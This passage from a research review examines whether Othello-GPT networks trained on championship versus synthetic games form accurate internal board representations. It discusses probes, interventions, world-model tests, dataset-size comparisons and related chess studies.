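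Nanda was wary of the method because gradient descent is powerful enough to push activations far from anything that occurs in normal use. Nanda still found the result convincing because the layers after the change had to compute the legal moves on the new board, and a meaningless disturbance would be unlikely to make them do so correctly.

### Which discs affect a prediction

Li and colleagues also used interventions to draw latent saliency maps, which colour each square by how much its disc contributes to a predicted move. Suppose the network predicts d6 and there is a white disc on d4. The researchers record the probability of d6, run the network again with the disc on d4 changed to black, and subtract the new probability from the old one. A large positive difference means the prediction depended on the white disc. They repeat this for the other occupied squares.

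For the synthetic network, the squares with high values were almost always the ones that made the move legal, which are the enemy discs it would outflank and the player's own disc at the far end of the row. The maps can miss some of these squares when a move outflanks discs in more than one direction, because the move stays legal if a change blocks only one row.

For the championship network, the discs that made the move legal usually had high values too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues explain that expert moves depend on the whole board, and that this network learned to make strategically good moves instead of learning the rules. That is plausible, since a strong player choosing between legal moves has to consider more than the discs that will flip.

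But the maps don't establish that the extra squares reflect strategy. The probes misread about six squares per board in this network, so an attempt to change one disc may disturb the representation of others, which could also spread high values across the map. Comparing the maps with an engine's evaluation of which discs matter would help distinguish strategy from noise.

### Too few games, or the wrong kind?

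The strategic explanation may also account for part of the gap in illegal moves. Suppose a position has eight legal moves. In random games each is equally likely, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 12.5% and every other square zero, which requires the network to identify exactly which moves are legal. Strong players may choose between only two of the eight. A network trained on their games can predict well without distinguishing the other six from illegal moves, but it will make a mistake when a move that is popular in similar games is illegal in this one.

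Nanda remarks that the network trained on good play seems to have a "much worse world model", and suggests that rough rules of thumb would use less of a network's capacity than tracking the board. Nanda estimates that the board takes up about 128 of the synthetic network's 512 dimensions, two for each square. Tracking the board has to improve the network's predictions enough during training to justify using that much capacity.

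The amount of data could explain the gap just as well. The synthetic training set has about 180 times as many games as the championship one. At 57.6 moves per game, the championship games provide about 6.5 million moves, and the synthetic games more than a billion. Computing the board from a list of moves is hard because a single disc can change colour many times, and 6.5 million examples may be too few.

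The human games are also less varied. Every WTHOR game opens with f5, so a pattern that appears in several orientations in the synthetic games may appear in only one in the human games. Li and colleagues changed the number of games, the way players chose moves and the variety of positions at once, so their comparison can't separate the effects. Separating them would require human and random datasets of equal size.

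The convolutional networks of Liskowski and colleagues also learned from WTHOR's human moves, yet they chose a legal move 99.99% of the time with eight convolutional layers and 99.95% with four. Learning from strategic moves therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning which moves are legal. These networks differed from Othello-GPT mainly in receiving the board as input, which suggests that Othello-GPT's difficulty with human games comes mostly from having to reconstruct the board from the moves.

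This evidence is only suggestive, because the convolutional networks had other advantages. Their design encodes which squares are neighbours, which Othello-GPT has to learn. With rotated and reflected copies, they also had about 37 million training examples, almost six times as many as the championship network, and splitting the data by position may have made their test easier. A closer comparison would give the board to a GPT-style network trained on the same championship games and measure how far its illegal-move rate fell below 5.17%.

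## What have later studies found with the championship games?

Few later studies have used the championship games. Most work on Othello-GPT, including the best-known follow-up to Li et al., uses networks trained on random games. The studies that do use the human games found that networks trained on them make illegal moves more often than those trained on random games, and one found that Li et al.'s championship network usually fails after a single unusual move. The most likely cause is a shortage of games, but no study has tested this properly.

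### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues found that linear probes misclassified more than a fifth of the squares on both networks. Nanda and colleagues cut the error to 0.4% by training the probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white.

A little arithmetic explains why this matters. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

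c = m × t

If the network stores whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, a linear probe can read that directly. But a linear probe can't use it to work out whether a disc is black or white, because the answer depends on whose turn it is and the probe's weights are fixed. A nonlinear probe can combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which is probably why Li et al.'s nonlinear probes worked.

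The new labels also made it simpler to change the board inside the network. Nanda and colleagues replaced Li et al.'s gradient descent with one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. When this method switched a disc's side, the network's predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method. It could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

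However, the board does not explain everything the network does. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use simpler shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves.

All of these results come from Li et al.'s synthetic network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks, also on random games, and got 99.5% accuracy with the same labels. They also found that a single-layer network held a linear representation of the board but did not use it to choose moves. If a probe succeeded on the championship network, an intervention would therefore still be needed to show that the network uses the representation.

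No published result shows that the new labels work on the championship network. Nanda and colleagues report no test of it, and Li et al. used linear probes for black and white, so the probes' failure is little evidence about "mine" and "yours". Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, says that the techniques worked poorly on a network trained on human Othello games, but gives no figures. Running the test would require replaying each game to find out whose turn it is, because WTHOR leaves out passes.

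In chess, the labels do work on human games. Karvonen trained networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as WTHOR contains. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. When Karvonen erased a piece from the network's internal board, 92% of its moves were legal on the changed board, up from 41% without the intervention. Training on human games therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning a linear representation of the board. Karvonen attributes the poor Othello results to the small dataset.

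### Do different routes to the same board give the same predictions?

Two Othello games can reach the same board by different sequences of moves. The moves f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 and f5 d6 c4 d3 c3 leave the same discs on the board, with White to move. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built tests on this idea and ran them on Li et al.'s two trained networks. They wanted something stricter than checking the next move, because a network can pass that check with almost no information about the game. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that always gives every column the same probability keeps no record of the board, yet it will be right more than 99% of the time because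 columns are rarely full.

The tests count a network as accepting a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%. They produce three scores:

- **Compression precision** uses two move lists that lead to the same board. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one list and check that it also accepts them after the other. A single disagreement fails the pair, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.
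- **Distinction precision** uses lists that lead to different boards. It takes the continuations that the network accepts after one list but not the other, and measures how many of them the rules really do allow on only the first board.
- **Distinction recall** starts from the continuations that the rules allow on only one of the boards, and measures how many of them the network also separates.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
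| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on synthetic games scores almost perfectly. The network trained on championship games misses about three quarters of the real differences between boards, and about a third of the differences it finds are false. It does no better than an untrained network on compression.

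The compression score of zero is less bad than it looks. The network trained on synthetic games gives each legal move about the same probability, usually well above 1%, and illegal moves almost none. A network trained on strong play gives many legal but bad moves a probability near 1%, so a small change can push a move across the 1% threshold. In a similar experiment on taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.0001%, and the compression score of a network trained on shortest routes rose from 0.10 to 0.70. They report no such check for Othello.

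When the players are human, the sequence of moves that led to a board may also help predict the next move. Karvonen's chess networks learned to estimate the players' skill from their moves, because weak and strong players choose differently in the same position. If a network trained on championship games did this, its predictions for the same board would justifiably vary with the earlier moves, and the compression test would penalise it.

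The test positions also favour the synthetic network. Vafa and colleagues took their boards from random games, which begin with f5 only a quarter of the time. Every WTHOR game begins with f5, so most of the test games open with a move that was rare or absent in the championship network's training data.

### What happens after an unexpected move?

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They let each network play out games and sometimes replaced its move with a different legal move, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest. They then counted the games that stayed legal to the end.

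| Chance of replacing each move | Championship, random move | Championship, lowest-ranked move | Synthetic, random move | Synthetic, lowest-ranked move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

In the 1% row, a game of 60 moves has a 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, chance of having no move replaced. If those games stayed legal, as the undisturbed ones did, only about a quarter of the games with a replacement stayed legal. Most games with a replacement had just one, so a single unusual but legal move was usually enough to make the championship network play an illegal move later.

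The perfect score without replacements is weak evidence of legal play because it may come from very few distinct games. In the taxi experiment, the networks always chose their most probable next step. If Vafa and colleagues did the same in Othello, a network with no moves replaced would play the same game every time from a given start. The championship network makes illegal moves on the more varied positions of real games.

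Vafa and colleagues say that earlier measures showed the two networks performing similarly, which understates the gap that Li et al. had already found in both illegal moves and probe errors. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) goes further, taking the result as a sign that a network can predict legal moves and represent the board almost perfectly while probably memorising statistics of its training games. But the championship network neither predicted legal moves nor represented the board almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues do add evidence that its partial representation of the board is of little use in unfamiliar positions.

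### Human and random games in equal numbers

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on whether the championship network failed because it had too few games or because of how people play. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen, on different numbers of championship and synthetic games.

Yuan and Søgaard's championship set has 132,588 games, 333 fewer than Li et al. took from the French federation's site, so it is probably nearly the same collection. Of these games, 95.0% ran to full length, and the shortest has four moves. Yuan and Søgaard held out the last 20,000 games for testing, which left 112,588 for training. If the games were in date order, as WTHOR's yearly files are, the models were tested on newer games than they trained on, which is somewhat harder than Li et al.'s random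 split.

| Training data | Illegal moves, one move ahead | Illegal moves, two moves ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All championship games | 3.3% to 13.7% | 21.9% to 37.2% |
| All synthetic games | below 0.1% | 2.8% to 6.2% |

The ranges cover the seven models. Error rates rise steeply at two moves ahead for both kinds of data. On human games, the lowest error rate at one move ahead was 3.3%. Two independent chances to make that error would give a rate of about 6.5%, yet the lowest rate at two moves ahead was 21.9%. But the rise is proportionally even larger for the synthetic games, so the harder task accounts for at least part of the increase.

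The results for GPT-2 without pretraining, meaning that it had not first learned from ordinary text, allow a comparison at equal size:

| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 112,588 (all championship games) | 5.6% | |
| 200,000 | | 13.6% |

When trained on 20,000 games, the model made fewer illegal moves with human games than with random ones. It also did better with all the championship games than with 200,000 random ones, although the random set was almost twice as large. The 5.6% figure is close to Li et al.'s 5.17%, so their result was not specific to one network.

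This is good evidence that a shortage of games explains much of the original gap. A network trained on a similar number of random games also makes many illegal moves, and the rate gets close to zero only with far more random games. If human play were the main obstacle, networks trained on championship games should have done worse than networks trained on the same number of random games.

But each model was tested on its own kind of game, so the comparison doesn't show that human games teach the rules better. Tournament players follow known openings and avoid most bad moves, so a model can often find a legal move by copying what people usually play. Random games reach unfamiliar positions within a few moves. A model would therefore probably make fewer illegal moves on the human test than on the random one, even with the same knowledge of the rules.

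*What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of human games, 25,657 from the website eOthello. With about 20,000 training games, Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal 20.3% of the time, close to the 17.7% that Yuan and Søgaard found. The rate was only 7.1% for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden parts of a sequence. Even with 1,000 games, BERT's rate was 10.5%, while an image network given a picture of the current board made illegal moves 37.6% of the time. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a list of human moves evidently contains many clues to the next legal move. The results also suggest that the number of games a network needs depends heavily on its design and training method.

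The two main studies each have a gap in their comparison. Yuan and Søgaard compared equal numbers of games but used different test sets. Vafa and colleagues used the same kind of test for both networks, but one network had trained on far more games. A new study could fill both gaps by training one network on 112,588 random games and another on the championship games, then testing both on human games, random games and games with replaced moves. The network trained on random games might well fail Vafa and colleagues' tests too.

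Evidence from chess is mixed. Karvonen's larger chess network won 69.6% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a strong chess program, but only 16.7% when each game started with 20 random moves. Adjusting the network's activations towards high skill raised its win rate in the random-start games to 43.2%. This suggests that a network trained on enough human games can cope with strange positions, and that part of its weakness there may come from imitating the kind of player who would get into them.

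The taxi experiment suggests that more data is not always enough. Vafa and colleagues trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes through Manhattan and a larger one on 31 million routes with simulated traffic delays. The larger network scored hardly any better on distinction and slightly worse on compression. A network trained on 91 million random routes scored almost perfectly on distinction. Routes chosen for a purpose may leave out the unusual cases that distinguish one place from another, and games between good players may do the same. However, the delayed routes were variations on the same trips, so they added less variety than their number suggests.

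### Do similar models share a picture of the board?

Yuan and Søgaard also compared their models' internal representations and found them highly similar. They argued that this is much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier studies had provided. Similarity across seven models does make it less likely that a finding results from one model's design. If GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 organise Othello moves in much the same way, the cause is probably the games themselves.

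However, the models could have similar representations without representing the board. If two models recorded only which squares had been played and which moves often come next, their representations could match closely even though neither included any disc's colour. Models trained on the same games should learn similar statistics of this kind, and the similarity should increase with more games. Chen and colleagues, who also compared representations across models, did find greater similarity with more training data, but this would happen whether the models were learning the board or better statistics.

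Evidence about whether a model represents the board has to come from probes and interventions. Li et al. and Nanda and colleagues used both on the network trained on synthetic games. Their evidence covers fewer models than similarity comparisons do, but it is more direct. Similarity is best used alongside these methods, for example to check whether a direction for "mine" found in one model matches the corresponding direction in another.

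### Why most studies use random games

Most interpretability work on Othello-GPT still uses synthetic games. Cao and colleagues studied a network trained on 20 million of them and found that linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones. They also tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the network's activations shifted from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method rated the illegal one more suspicious about 68% of the time. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello with different rules, also using 20 million random games for each variant.

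A computer can generate as many random games as a study needs, and with random games researchers don't have to separate a network's knowledge of the rules from its knowledge of good play. The network trained on them also represents the board more accurately, which makes its representation easier to study.

The preference for random games has spread to chess. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes chess networks trained on random games as well as selected ones, citing the results of Li et al. and Vafa et al. as the reason. It interprets those results as showing that random games teach the true world model better. The Othello results don't establish this, because there were also far more random games than championship games.

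Even 20 million random games may not produce a network that uses the whole board for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other researchers gave networks trained on random games small new tasks whose answers depended on the board. The networks often gave different answers for the same board, or the same answer for different boards. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to output the board. It got some discs wrong, but the incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had apparently learned enough of the board to predict the next move, which is all its original training required.
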